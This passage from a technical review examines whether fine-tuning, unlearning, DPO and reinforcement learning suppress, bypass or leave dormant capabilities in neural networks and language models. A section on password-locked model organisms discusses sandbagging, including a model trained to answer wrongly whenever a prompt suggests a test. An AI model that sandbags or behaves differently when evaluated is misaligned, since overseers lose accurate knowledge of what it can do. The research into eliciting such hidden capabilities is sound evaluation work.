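The researchers measured how well the output detects B using AUROC, the chance that the output is higher for a random input that contains B than for a random input that doesn't, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. The silenced networks scored 0.505. When the researchers restored a single number, the bias saved from before suppression, the score rose to 0.815. A comparable set of 30 networks had scored 0.853 before suppression.

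With a threshold that allowed about 1% false alarms, the restored output detected 35.5% of the inputs containing B. This partial recovery is still good evidence for the second claim. A bias adds the same amount to the score on every input, so it can lift scores above zero but can't change which inputs score higher than others. The ability to tell the inputs apart had to come from the rest of the network.

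Making a silent output louder is not enough to show recovery, as another of their interventions demonstrates. They replaced the ReLU with an absolute value, so that a score of −0.5 gives an output of 0.5. Suppose that q is 0.5, the suppressed bias is −0.8, the original bias was 0 and any feature present has size 0.6:

| Feature present | Score when suppressed | Output with ReLU | Output with absolute value | Output with bias restored |
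|---|---|---|---|---|
| B only | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| A only | −1.1 | 0 | 1.1 | 0 |
| Neither | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |

The absolute value raises the output on every input, but raises it least when B is there. In the real networks this intervention gave an AUROC of 0.159, and B's output averaged 0.766 on an input with no features at all. Anyone who tested only inputs containing B would have seen the output rise and concluded that the feature was back. (A score so far below 0.5 does show that the network still has information about B, but the output has it backwards.)

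The penalty favors shrinking B's output rather than destroying the information in it. For a B of true size t and an output y, the relevant part of the loss is (y − t)²/16 + y², which is smallest at y = t/17. The ideal response is thus only to scale B's output down by a factor of 17. Training with ReLU overshot this and mostly clipped the output to zero. With GELU, a smoother function that lets small negative values through, B's typical output fell from 0.136 to 0.007, but its AUROC barely changed, from 0.853 to 0.851, so the smaller outputs were about as informative as before.

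All of this depends on the frozen encoder, which guarantees that h still carries B. When Samanta and colleagues let the encoder train as fast as the decoder, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501. The length of the encoder's weights for B had shrunk from 0.2 to 0.0023.

The penalty on B turned out not to be needed for this. In a follow-up, the researchers took silenced networks, unfroze the encoder and trained only the other 15 outputs. The weights for B shrank just as far. When they ran the same training with B always absent from the inputs, the weights stayed at 0.2. B was disappearing because it disturbed the other outputs. The paper expresses the cost as

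L(v) = L(0) + (σ²/n) vᵀHv,

where L is now the error on the other outputs, v is B's contribution to h, σ² is how much B varies, n is the number of outputs in the average, and H describes how strongly the other outputs react to v. Any contribution that they react to adds error, so training shrinks it. The formula assumes that the rest of the network stays fixed, which was not true in the experiment, but it gives a plausible reason for what happened. It also shows when a silenced mechanism is unlikely to survive as a leftover, namely when it shares space with something that training still rewards.

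Even then, some trace of B remained. The score of a linear probe, which can only compute a weighted sum of the activations, fell from 0.867 to 0.511. A more flexible decision-tree probe still scored 0.722, down from 0.931, though adding a little noise reduced its score to chance. The feature was no longer suppressed in the sense of the second claim, since undoing the change to the bias did not bring it back. Whether it was erased depends on how much training the network would need to relearn it, which the probes don't measure.

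Developers who fine-tune a network rarely freeze most of it, and larger networks have many layers in which a signal can change. Adding one trainable layer to the autoencoder cut the AUROC after bias restoration to 0.538, compared with 0.787 before suppression. The single-bias result is therefore better treated as a clear example of suppression than as evidence of how often it occurs.

### Wrappers

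The idea that fine-tuning mostly covers up old capabilities owes much to Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*. They proposed that if a pretrained network computes some function f(x), fine-tuning often produces g(f(x)), where g is a small transformation they call a "wrapper". By their definition, a network has a capability if a simple linear readout at some layer gives the right answers across a stated range of inputs, even if the network's output never shows it.

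Their main experiment used small transformers that had learned to count letters in a string. In one version, nearly all the counting practice in pretraining was on the letter a. The researchers then fine-tuned the network to count b's, using strings that always had exactly one more b than a. A network can get all of these right by counting the a's, as before, and using a wrapper that adds one to the result.

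The fine-tuned networks behaved as though they had learned this shortcut, doing well on strings that followed the pattern and badly on others. Jain and colleagues then looked for neurons whose removal would most improve performance on the old task. When fine-tuning had used a small learning rate (which sets the size of each adjustment to the weights), deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored the ability to count a's, and performance on b's dropped. A linear probe could still read the number of a's from the activations.

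This supports both claims reasonably well. The count was present inside the network, and removing a few components restored it to the output. The researchers used the old task to choose which neurons to delete, but deleting a dozen neurons is unlikely to have taught the network to count. The network was also using its count of a's to answer questions about b's, so the count was co-opted as well as suppressed. In the refusal network, by contrast, the product is not used for anything else.

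The researchers fine-tuned at either a tenth or a hundredth of the pretraining learning rate. At the higher rate, the probe recovered the old count less accurately in networks that had been trained very little on counting b's. The researchers also fine-tuned networks with the counting program compiled directly into their weights, so they knew from the start how the program worked. In these networks, attention stayed on the old letter unless the learning rate was high and the fine-tuning strings offered no shortcut.

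Jain and colleagues also "revived" capabilities by training the networks on the old task again. Networks with plenty of earlier practice at counting b's recovered the ability to count a's in 100 to 1,000 steps, while those with almost none took about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count b's needed about 4,500 steps to learn to count a's, and learned only at the higher learning rate. The wrapper is clearest in the networks with almost no earlier practice, but they were not much faster than the comparison network, so for them revival is weaker evidence than pruning.

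They then tested models that write short children's stories, a task closer to ordinary language. The models learned in pretraining to include a plot twist on request, and the researchers fine-tuned them to stop. When the fine-tuning data was only filtered to remove twists, the models still included one in 44% or 69% of stories, depending on the learning rate. Adding randomisation reduced this to 12%, the same as in a control model that had never seen twists in pretraining.

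After 30 steps of training on twists, the two randomised models reached 44% and 56%, and the control 31%. After 3,000 steps, all three were at 75% or more. The earlier training evidently left something useful behind, but by these numbers it was only a head start. The probes gave stronger evidence, showing that at the lower learning rate, none of the fine-tuning methods removed a meaningful amount of information about twists from the activations.

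### Attempts to make a network forget

Fine-tuning on a new task may leave an old capability in place because nothing in the training is aimed at removing it. Researchers have also trained networks specifically to lose a capability. They often call this "unlearning", but they disagree about what should count as unlearning.

Zhang, Choshen and Andreas (2024), in *Unforgettable Generalization in Language Models*, used a blunt method. They took Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and fine-tuned it on one of 21 tasks, each with two possible answers to every question. They then continued training on the same questions with the answers chosen at random. A model that had fully lost the skill would score 50% on new questions. Since models start from different levels, they also calculated

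forget ratio = (accuracy after fine-tuning − accuracy after forgetting) / (accuracy after fine-tuning − ½),

which is 1 if the model ends up guessing and 0 if it does as well as before.

The results varied widely. Accuracy fell to 50% on one test of whether a sentence follows from another, but stayed at 86% on a set of easy school science questions, even though the model had learned to give near-random answers to the science questions used in the forgetting. Difficulty doesn't explain the pattern, because accuracy on a harder set of science questions fell to 50%. Skills tended to be easier to remove if the model had been less confident in its answers, or if its activations varied less from one question to the next, but neither was a strong predictor.

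What the model forgot depended more on the task it was tested on than on the task it was trained on. Training it on random answers to science questions could leave its performance on other science questions intact, yet reduce it to guessing on questions about sentences. The pattern was broadly the same in GPT-J (6 billion weights) and GPT-2 (124 million).

Where accuracy stayed high, the capability still showed, so it was not suppressed. In the cases where the model was reduced to guessing, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to judge from the activations whether a proposed answer was correct. The probe did about as well after the forgetting as before, and they conclude that the forgetting was shallow.

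That supports the first claim, though not conclusively. The researchers trained the probe on correctly labelled examples, so it may have learned to do part of the task itself from general features of the text. The second claim remains untested because they did not undo a specific change and show that the answers came back. They also stopped each forgetting run as soon as accuracy on the test fell below 50%. By then the model had received just enough training to change its answers, which is when one would most expect the information to survive.

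Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, tested restoration directly, but in an image classifier. They took a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, which had learned from a large collection of labelled images, and fine-tuned it on two smaller sets of ten classes each. They then applied 12 unlearning methods to make it forget one class, such as birds. To look inside, they used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that re-expresses activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. They picked out the features that were specific to birds, and adjusted them in the unlearned network with the formula

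new value = unlearned value + α × (original value − unlearned value).

The researchers got the original value by showing the same image to the network as it was before unlearning. Setting α = 1 would copy that value across, but they used α = 10 to amplify the difference.

Most of the methods looked successful until this test. Training on random labels, for instance, had reduced accuracy on birds to 0%, but intervening at any of the three layers tested raised it to 100%. The researchers see this as a sign of suppression, because the later layers could still recognise a bird once the features were restored.

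Their own control makes that reading doubtful. One of the 12 methods was to go back to the pretrained network and fine-tune it without any birds. The resulting network had never learned to choose "bird" as one of the ten answers, so there was no such ability for later training to suppress. Yet the intervention raised its accuracy on birds from 0% to between 96% and 100%. Jang and colleagues reply that general visual features of birds survive from pretraining, which is probably true. But for every image, the procedure also brings in the response of a network that has learned to answer "bird", and multiplies the difference by ten. The intervention may therefore be supplying much of the answer, whereas restoring the autoencoder's bias supplied no information about individual inputs.

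The opposite result is ambiguous too. A method that resets whole layers stayed at 0% after the intervention, which Jang and colleagues describe as effective deletion. But the reset layers may only have lost the ability to use the features they receive, in which case the bird features could still exist in earlier layers.

### Toxic language: bypass or counteraction?

The best-known candidate for bypass comes from preference training. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of possible continuations of a text, making the preferred one more likely relative to the other while discouraging large departures from the original model. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, used DPO to make GPT-2 medium, a model with about 355 million weights, less likely to produce insults and obscenities.

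About half the components of such a model are layers of neurons that work as follows:

output = Σ σ(x·k_i) v_i, summed over the neurons i.

The better the incoming activations x match a neuron's pattern k_i, the more of its vector v_i the neuron adds to the running total that later layers take as input, with σ setting the strength of the response. Lee and colleagues found neurons whose v_i made swear words or insults more likely. Subtracting one of these vectors from the model's activations noticeably reduced the toxicity of its output, so the vectors do contribute to toxic output.

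DPO cut the model's average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208 but barely changed its weights, including those of the toxic neurons. Many tiny adjustments in earlier layers added up to a consistent shift in the activations, away from the patterns that set off the toxic neurons. These neurons fired less, but they could still contribute as much toxicity as before when they did fire. When the researchers slightly edited seven of them to respond more readily, the score went back up to 0.458.

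On this account, DPO leaves the toxic mechanism intact but bypasses it, so it seldom starts. The edit is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because making toxic neurons more responsive would probably increase toxicity in any model that contains them, whatever DPO had done. The edit shows that the neurons still work, but not that DPO achieved most of its effect by avoiding them.

Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) tested the bypass account with patching in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* They took the model from before DPO and set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activation levels. If the bypass account were complete, toxicity should have fallen about as far as it did under DPO. Patching produced 24% of DPO's full reduction in GPT-2 medium, and between 2.5% and 16.5% in three larger models, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B.

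The rest came from slight changes across nearly all the neurons. Just over half of them pushed the output less towards toxicity than before and the others pushed it more, which produced a small net shift away from toxicity. The first group included neurons that promote toxic words and had become less active, and neurons that suppress toxic words and had become more active. When the researchers patched all the neurons in this group, toxicity fell further than under DPO in two models and nearly as far in the other two.

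DPO therefore seems to bypass some neurons that promote toxic words, so that they stop firing, and to counteract others, which keep firing while other neurons cancel their contribution. "Suppression" better describes the second case. Yang and colleagues could not separate the two cases for toxicity as a whole, partly because they measured it along a single direction in the activations. In a trial with three directions, a single neuron could promote toxicity along one and reduce it along another.

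*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) still repeats the bypass account, but it also reports that an existing unlearning method worked poorly on toxicity because toxicity is spread across many layers. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) fits better with the later analysis. It compares DPO with a method designed to erase toxic content from the activations, and finds that DPO makes smaller changes spread over more words and layers, while the erasure method concentrates its changes in the deeper layers and on the toxic words.

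These diffuse changes are quite unlike the wrappers in the counting networks, where a few neurons accounted for most of the effect. Lee and colleagues conjecture that the difference comes from DPO's penalty for departing from the original model, which ordinary fine-tuning lacks. Such a penalty would favour many tiny changes over a few large ones. Nobody has yet tested this by training the same model on the same task with and without the penalty. If the conjecture is right, models trained with the penalty may often have no single component to remove, and the requirement of an "identifiable" change will be hard to meet for them.

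### Models with a password

In all these cases, researchers had to infer what the network could still do. To test their methods on a known case, they also deliberately build models that hide a capability. A password-locked model performs well when a certain phrase appears in the prompt and badly otherwise. The online post *Password-locked models* describes an early example in which a model added up a row of single digits. The model included every digit when given the password, but only the first six without it.

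Such models imitate "sandbagging", deliberately doing worse on a test than one could. The password shows that they have the capability, but researchers don't know in advance how the models suppress it. A locked model might compute the full sum and discard it, or it might never use the seventh number.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation with Password-Locked Models* (2024) measured how much fine-tuning is needed to recover the hidden performance without the password. On tasks that call for a long written answer, one good demonstration was often enough. One example can't teach a model to write programs, so this is strong evidence that the lock left the capability in place. A broad multiple-choice exam took a few hundred demonstrations. Demonstrations that were often wrong recovered less of the performance, however many were used. After reinforcement learning, some of the small models in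 the original post still performed much better with the password than without it.

In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (August 2026), Le, Tan and Williams-King compared the activations of password-locked models in their honest and underperforming states. The difference lay largely along one direction at each layer. They then ran each model without the password and, at a few layers, set the activations' position along that direction to the honest value, without changing the weights. Across eleven models with between 1.5 and 32 billion weights, this recovered 94 to 101% of the performance that the lock had hidden. Fine-tuning did about as well, and the same kind of change in a random direction had no effect.

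The researchers write the same value into the activations whatever the question is, so the intervention can't be supplying answers. In this way it is more like the restored bias in the autoencoder than the bird features copied from image to image. Also like the restored bias, moving the activations part of the way had almost no effect in a model they examined closely, until the activations crossed a threshold and accuracy jumped. Earlier researchers had reported that adjusting activations failed to unlock such models, and Le and colleagues think one reason is that the adjustments stopped short of the threshold.

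The direction also seems to represent the withholding rather than the subject matter, since one found using school science questions worked on models withholding answers in other fields. But the direction differed depending on whether models underperformed because of an instruction, fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, and one from a model following an instruction did not unlock a fine-tuned model. These results show no sign of a general "sandbagging" direction that would work across all such models.

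One of their models gives unusually direct evidence that the model uses its knowledge while underperforming. They trained it by reinforcement learning to answer wrongly whenever the prompt suggested a test. It scored 85% in ordinary contexts and 4% on supposed tests. Guessing would score about 25% on questions with four options, so the model must be able to identify the right answers to avoid them so consistently.

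In the companion paper, *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026) asked at what stage the lock takes effect. They propose that early layers encode a signal to underperform, and a later layer uses it to settle on an answer. A correction made too early would fail because the following layers write the signal again, and one made too late would fail because the answer is already fixed. A correction at a single layer between those points should be enough. Such a correction worked in 28 of 33 runs on three models with 7 to 8 billion weights, with a median recovery of 96%. These locks therefore change which answer the model settles on, rather than covering up a finished answer at the last moment.

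Some locks resist this kind of correction. *The Elicitation Game* describes password-locked models that received a second round of training, called circuit-breaking. This training pushes the activations far from their original values across a band of layers when the password is missing. On one such model, the correction that had recovered 99% from a plain lock slightly worsened performance, and fine-tuning recovered less than a fifth.

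Someone who didn't know about the password might have concluded that the capability was gone. But with the password, the model was within 4 percentage points of its original accuracy, and removing the weights added by circuit-breaking turned it back into an ordinary locked model. Tan and colleagues also restored full performance by supplying every layer with the internal trace that the password normally leaves. By the second claim, the capability is suppressed. The first claim is less certain, because if the activations are scrambled throughout, the mechanism may not be running at all without the password, which would make this a case of bypass.

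The same models show how a crude score can exaggerate recovery. On a circuit-broken model released by other researchers, Le and colleagues seemed to recover 89% of the hidden performance when they looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. When they let the model write freely, much of the text was incoherent, and they could count only 35% as real recovery. The answer-letter score, like the absolute value in the autoencoder, measured only part of the capability.

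It is uncertain how far any of this applies to models that nobody has deliberately locked. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found that training on a narrow topic leaves strong and easily interpreted biases in a model's activations. A lock that researchers install through narrow training may therefore be much easier to find than suppression that develops over long and varied training. The conference slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* add that a real model might follow something more complicated than a simple rule about when to perform, and might never show the hidden capability. Researchers would then have no example of the model performing at its full ability to use for comparison, and reinforcement learning would have no successful attempts to reward.

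## Dormant capabilities: intact but unused

A dormant capability is complete and nothing inhibits it, but the network's usual inputs or default behavior leave it unused. The quick-answer network usually gives a number immediately, without starting the multiplication, so there is no hidden product for another component to block. If its developers had added training that stopped it from writing out its steps, the same failure would count as suppression.

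Whether a capability is "in place" depends on how hard someone looks for it. A language model gives every possible next token some probability, so any model asked for 347 × 682 enough times will print 236,654. Similarly, a network with random weights could learn to multiply with enough training, but nobody would say that the skill had been dormant in it. Anyone who claims that a capability is dormant therefore needs to state how many answers the tester may sample, how long the prompt may be, which tools are available, and how much training is allowed.

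Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, define a model's "accessible support" as the set of behaviours it can produce in practice, within limits on sampling, search and training. They call training elicitation if it only makes these behaviours more likely, and creation if it adds to the set. The type of training doesn't determine which has happened. A model that imitates a stronger model's answers may pick up methods it would never have produced, while reinforcement learning may only make a model's own rare successes common.

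Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty for departing from the original model. The ideal result of such training is

q(y|x) = p₀(y|x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where p₀ is the original probability of answer y to prompt x, R is the reward, β is the strength of the penalty, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Suppose a model answers a question correctly once in 1,000 attempts, and a correct answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0. With β = 0.2, training would raise its success rate to 13%. With β = 0.1, it would raise it to 96%. A huge and sudden improvement can therefore come entirely from reweighting answers that the model already gave.

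In the formula, p₀ is never exactly zero, so only the budget separates elicitation from creation. Li and Liu don't offer a single way to measure accessible support, so two researchers could agree on all the results of an experiment and still disagree about whether it created a capability.

### Base models that catch up

The best-known evidence for dormant reasoning comes from Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program scores each attempt by checking the final answer or running the code. They tested the models on mathematics, programming and questions about images, sampling up to 1,024 answers to each problem.

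To estimate pass@k, they sampled n answers to a problem, counted the correct ones, c, and calculated

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k answers that contain no correct one. With ten answers, one of them correct, pass@5 is 1 − 126/252, or 50%. They then averaged over all the problems.

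The trained models did better when k was small, but the base models (before reinforcement learning) caught up and usually overtook them as k grew. In one experiment on held-out competition problems, training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's pass@1 from 10.2% to 28.3%, but its pass@256 fell from 69.1% to 63.9%.

The two versions also solved largely the same problems. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a range of programming problems, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of those. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave fairly high probability to the trained model's written reasoning, though they checked this on only two problems.

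They conclude that RLVR makes a model more likely to use reasoning it could already produce, and does not give it new reasoning abilities. On this view, most of what the trained models could do was dormant in the base models, if the base models are allowed a few hundred samples. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's written reasoning beat its base model at every number of samples they tested.

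### What a rare success shows

The simplest objection is that a large k rewards guessing. If a model has a one-in-ten chance of guessing correctly, 50 samples will include a correct answer 1 − 0.9⁵⁰ = 99.5% of the time. *Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of probability problems whose answers took only 30 different values. A base model reached a pass@k of 100% on these problems with 8,192 samples, but picking among the 30 values at random would reach 98.7% with 128.

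Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and the base models caught up on programming too. In mathematics, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 school-level problems and to five of six AIME problems, excluding a seventh they found ambiguous. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) also reports that valid reasoning generally supported the correct answers in a random sample of outputs.

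Judging reasoning is harder than these counts suggest. Yue and colleagues present a base model's answer to an AIME problem about residents' possessions as an example of correct reasoning. The model can clearly set up the problem, since it chooses a valid formula, but it makes two arithmetic mistakes. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then adds 437 and 468 and gets 805 instead of 905. The mistakes cancel out when it subtracts one total from the other, so it reaches the correct answer of 73 partly by luck.

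One response is to use a smaller k. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends values between 2 and 32. Dragoi and colleagues instead set a minimum success rate. Their measure, Cover@τ, is the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the model's answers are correct. If G(τ) stands for this share, then

pass@k = ∫ k(1 − τ)^(k−1) G(τ) dτ, for τ from 0 to 1.

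Pass@k is thus a weighted average of Cover@τ, and when k is large, nearly all the weight falls on very low success-rate thresholds (τ). At k = 256, the average threshold is about 0.4%. On five kinds of generated mathematics problems that differed from the training problems, the base model got at least 20% of its answers right on 14.9% of problems, and at least 80% right on 1.1%. After a standard form of RLVR, these shares rose to 22.7% and 12.0%.

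Even after lucky guesses are ruled out, a low success rate has two possible explanations. Suppose one model picks the right method for a problem once in 1,024 attempts and then always carries it out correctly. Another model always picks the right method, but the method has ten steps and the model gets each of them right half the time. Both succeed about once in 1,024 attempts, so their pass@k curves are the same. Only the first has a dormant capability, since the second uses its capability every time but unreliably. Training could improve the first model by making it pick the right method more often, or the second by making it more accurate at each step. Pass@k alone can't show which of these RLVR has done.

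### Gains at large k

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model may have learned something in training even if its pass@k fell. RLVR commonly samples eight answers per problem at each step. If one of the eight is correct, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and pass@256 is already 1 − (7/8)²⁵⁶, or practically 100%. Further training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it concentrates the model on fewer lines of reasoning, which can leave it unable to solve other problems. In their run, pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

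They then trained a model only on problems where all eight answers were wrong. On difficult tests, its pass@256 rose above the base model's. But a model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 92% chance of failing eight times in a row, and also a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256 attempts. The base model may therefore already have been able to solve many of these problems. When all eight answers are wrong, training also has no correct answer to reinforce and can only make the wrong ones less likely. A gain from such training looks more like a shift towards methods the model already had than like learning a new one.

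Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model failed 256 times became solvable during ordinary RLVR, although more problems went from solvable to unsolvable. Chance would produce some changes in both directions, because a model with a 0.3% success rate on a problem would fail 256 times in a row 46% of the time.

A stranger training method produced larger gains. In *Weak-to-Strong Elicitation via Mismatched Wrong Drafts*, Deng (2026) trained a mathematics model, Mathstral-7B, on prompts that contained a problem and a smaller model's wrong attempt at a different problem. The test prompts contained no such attempts. Pass@1024 rose from 58.4% to 72.6% on AIME 2025 and from 62.7% to 71.7% on AIME 2026, and the trained model was ahead at every smaller k. Across the two exams' 60 problems, it solved 13 that the base model never solved and failed to solve two that the base model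 could.

These results challenge the idea that reinforcement learning can only favour what a base model already does. But they come from two training runs and depend on the format of the prompt. The base model's pass@1024 changed by 6 to 7 points when Deng changed the format. When the trained model got the format the base model had used, its lead shrank to 2.5 points on the 2025 AIME problems and 3 points on the 2026 ones. On the 2024 problems, which the models may have seen in earlier training, the trained model solved three that the base model had failed and failed four that the base model had solved.

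Deng calls this elicitation in the paper's title but describes the 13 new problems in the text as cases of "capability creation". Under Li and Liu's definitions, they count as creation for Deng's budget of 2,048 samples with one prompt format. With more samples or a better prompt, the base model might solve some of them.

Results also vary with the task. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) found that models trained to rate image quality beat their base models at every sampling budget, but much of this advantage shrank or disappeared on kinds of images that differed from the training data. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) takes the stricter view that ordinary RLVR without outside exploration can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the base model contains. A survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), describes a consensus between these positions,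 that reinforcement learning makes a model more consistent on tasks it can already do and may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its abilities. At that edge, a small change in the sampling budget can change whether a behaviour is classified as created or elicited.

### Training with random rewards

Sampling can only show what a model does with its current weights. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) ask how much a model can improve through training with rewards that carry no information about which answers are correct. If such training makes the model much better at a task, the rewards can't have taught it the task, so the model must already have had at least part of what it needed.

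They define a model's "reachability" as

Reach_B(θ₀) = sup E[J(A_B(θ₀))], over all permitted procedures A.

Here θ₀ is the starting checkpoint, B is the training budget, A_B(θ₀) is the checkpoint that procedure A produces within that budget, and J is its score on the task. E averages the score over the randomness of training. Reachability is the highest average score that any permitted procedure can reach or approach, which is what "sup" denotes.

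The main procedure is reinforcement learning in which the model writes four answers to a problem and a fair coin toss gives each answer a reward of 1 or 0. These rewards reveal nothing about correctness because training never uses the answer key. Suppose the procedure were run twice with the same coin tosses and other random choices, but the researchers held a correct key in one run and a key full of errors in the other. The network would have the same weights at every step of both runs.

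Random rewards can still change the model. The updates they produce cancel out on average, but not exactly in any single run, so the weights drift. Which directions they can drift in depends on the prompts and on the answers the model tends to write. Some runs will therefore make existing useful behaviour more common, and others will damage it.

Mao and colleagues applied this to OLMo-2, a model with 7 billion weights whose developers released checkpoints from many stages of its training. They tested it on 200 generated arithmetic word problems. The checkpoints taken after 462 billion and 839 billion tokens of pretraining both scored 3.5%. The researchers then trained each checkpoint four times, for 500 steps each time, rewarding correct answers. The best run from the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5%, and the best from the later one reached 55%.

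These headline figures come from the best runs, but reachability is defined using an average. On average, the earlier checkpoint gained 1.8 points and the later one 27.6, so the difference is real but smaller than the best runs suggest. This difference doesn't show that arithmetic was dormant in the later checkpoint, because the training rewarded correct answers. With random rewards, no run from either checkpoint got above 4.5%. The later checkpoint was better prepared to learn arithmetic, perhaps because it already had more of the necessary components.

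Random rewards began to work well only in mid-training, a stage after the main pretraining that uses more carefully selected text. At the first mid-training checkpoint, they raised the average score by 26.8 points from a start of 13.5%. Four of the eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the other four between 2.5% and 17.5%. The effect was not stable. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the average gain was positive at eight and negative at four, ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points. (Mao and colleagues use "dormant" for the earliest stage, when neither kind of reward helps, which is nearly the opposite of its meaning here.)

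The gap between best and average results is even wider in two of their other experiments:

| Starting checkpoint | Training | Starting score | Best final score | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 462 billion tokens | Correct rewards | 3.5% | 8.5% | +1.8 |
| 839 billion tokens | Correct rewards | 3.5% | 55% | +27.6 |
| First in mid-training | Random rewards | 13.5% | 77.5% | +26.8 |
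| First in mid-training | Random rewards on answers from the last pretraining checkpoint | 13.5% | 80% | +4.5 |
| Last in mid-training | Random rewards, with a maths instruction and random tokens | 20.5% | 68.5% | −3.0 |
| Last in mid-training | Random rewards, with random tokens only | 20.5% | 23% | −0.1 |

The fourth row comes from an experiment that tested whether the gains from random rewards depend on the quality of a model's own answers. Other researchers had proposed this explanation, reasoning that a more accurate model writes fewer wrong answers for the coin to reward. Mao and colleagues saved answers from the last pretraining checkpoint and the first mid-training one, then trained both checkpoints on each set with identical coin tosses. On the pretraining checkpoint's answers, the pretraining checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the mid-training one 4.5. On the mid-training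 checkpoint's answers, they gained 2.9 and 13.7 respectively.

Since both checkpoints learned from the same answers and rewards, any difference between them must come from the checkpoints themselves. But only one of the six planned statistical tests was significant after correction. It showed that the mid-training checkpoint's score changed more, whether up or down, when both learned from the pretraining checkpoint's answers. The tests did not establish that the mid-training checkpoint improved more.

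The last two rows test whether training needs real questions. In one condition, the researchers kept the instruction to solve a maths problem but replaced the question with random tokens. In the other, they made the entire prompt random. Half of the 32 runs with the instruction changed the score by more than 10 points, and none of the 32 runs without it did. The instruction seems to matter, though the two conditions also differed in other ways, such as which tokens the random text could include.

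However, most of the large score changes with the instruction were losses. Only four runs gained more than 10 points, and the average score fell from 20.5% to 17.5%. The best run reached 68.5%, so training can sometimes produce a score that high. But by the paper's definition, this procedure gives no evidence that the checkpoint can reach a higher average score than it started with.

Choosing the best run also uses information about the answers, because someone has to grade all the runs to find it. Mao and colleagues calculate that a choice among eight runs carries at most three bits of information, but they point out that a single bit can be enough to pick a perfect run over a poor one.

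Some of the improvement may also come from how the researchers scored answers. The models often solved a problem and then wrote another, and the scoring program could take a number from the wrong one. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the last pretraining checkpoint's starting score rose from 2.5% to 41.5%. They had not validated this second scoring rule, but the higher score suggests that much of the apparently missing ability was already visible in the model's output.

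The strongest evidence for a dormant capability in these experiments is the average gain of 26.8 points at the first mid-training checkpoint. But Mao and colleagues caution that the model can still learn from the prompts and from its own answers, so even this gain doesn't show that the whole capability existed beforehand.

### When the prompt does the work

Some abilities appear only when a model has a long prompt or tools. It can then be hard to tell whether the model already had the ability or whether the prompt or tools supplied it.

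If the words "show your working" are enough to make the quick-answer network multiply, it already had the ability, because those words contain nothing about multiplication. A prompt that states the product gives the network the answer, so a correct response would not show that it can multiply. The effect of a page that explains long multiplication depends on the network. The page would only prompt the quick-answer network to use a method it already has, but it would supply the missing method to the half-taught network, which has the parts of the method but can't yet combine them.

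One way to decide is to look for the least informative prompt that works. If a model succeeds only when the prompt contains the method, it has shown that it can follow written instructions. That ability may well have been dormant, but it is different from knowing how to multiply. Worked examples are harder to classify because they can convey the method, the format of the answer, or just which task to attempt. Yue and colleagues left them out of their base models' prompts for this reason, even though the models then often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers.

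When a model can use tools, whether a capability counts as dormant or absent depends on how the capability is described. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao et al., 2026) gives the example of a question about the nationality of a film's director. A model that doesn't know who the director is has to search for the name, then search for that person's nationality. If it may search only once, sampling more answers won't provide the missing fact. The paper's measure, PASS@(k, T), therefore limits both the number of attempts (k) and the rounds of tool use in each attempt (T). If a model succeeds as soon as T rises from 1 to 2, its ability to find the answer by searching was dormant, while its ability to answer from memory was absent and remains so.

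Zhai and colleagues used this measure to test whether reinforcement learning gives models new abilities with tools. On 100 questions that required one search to build on another, with 64 attempts and five rounds, the base model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five questions and losing one. Zhai and colleagues call this a real expansion of capability, but a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time. On questions that needed two separate searches, the trained model again gained five and lost one. Across both sets, it gained ten and lost two, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 4% of the time. On mathematics problems, which the training did not cover, the model gained three and lost three.

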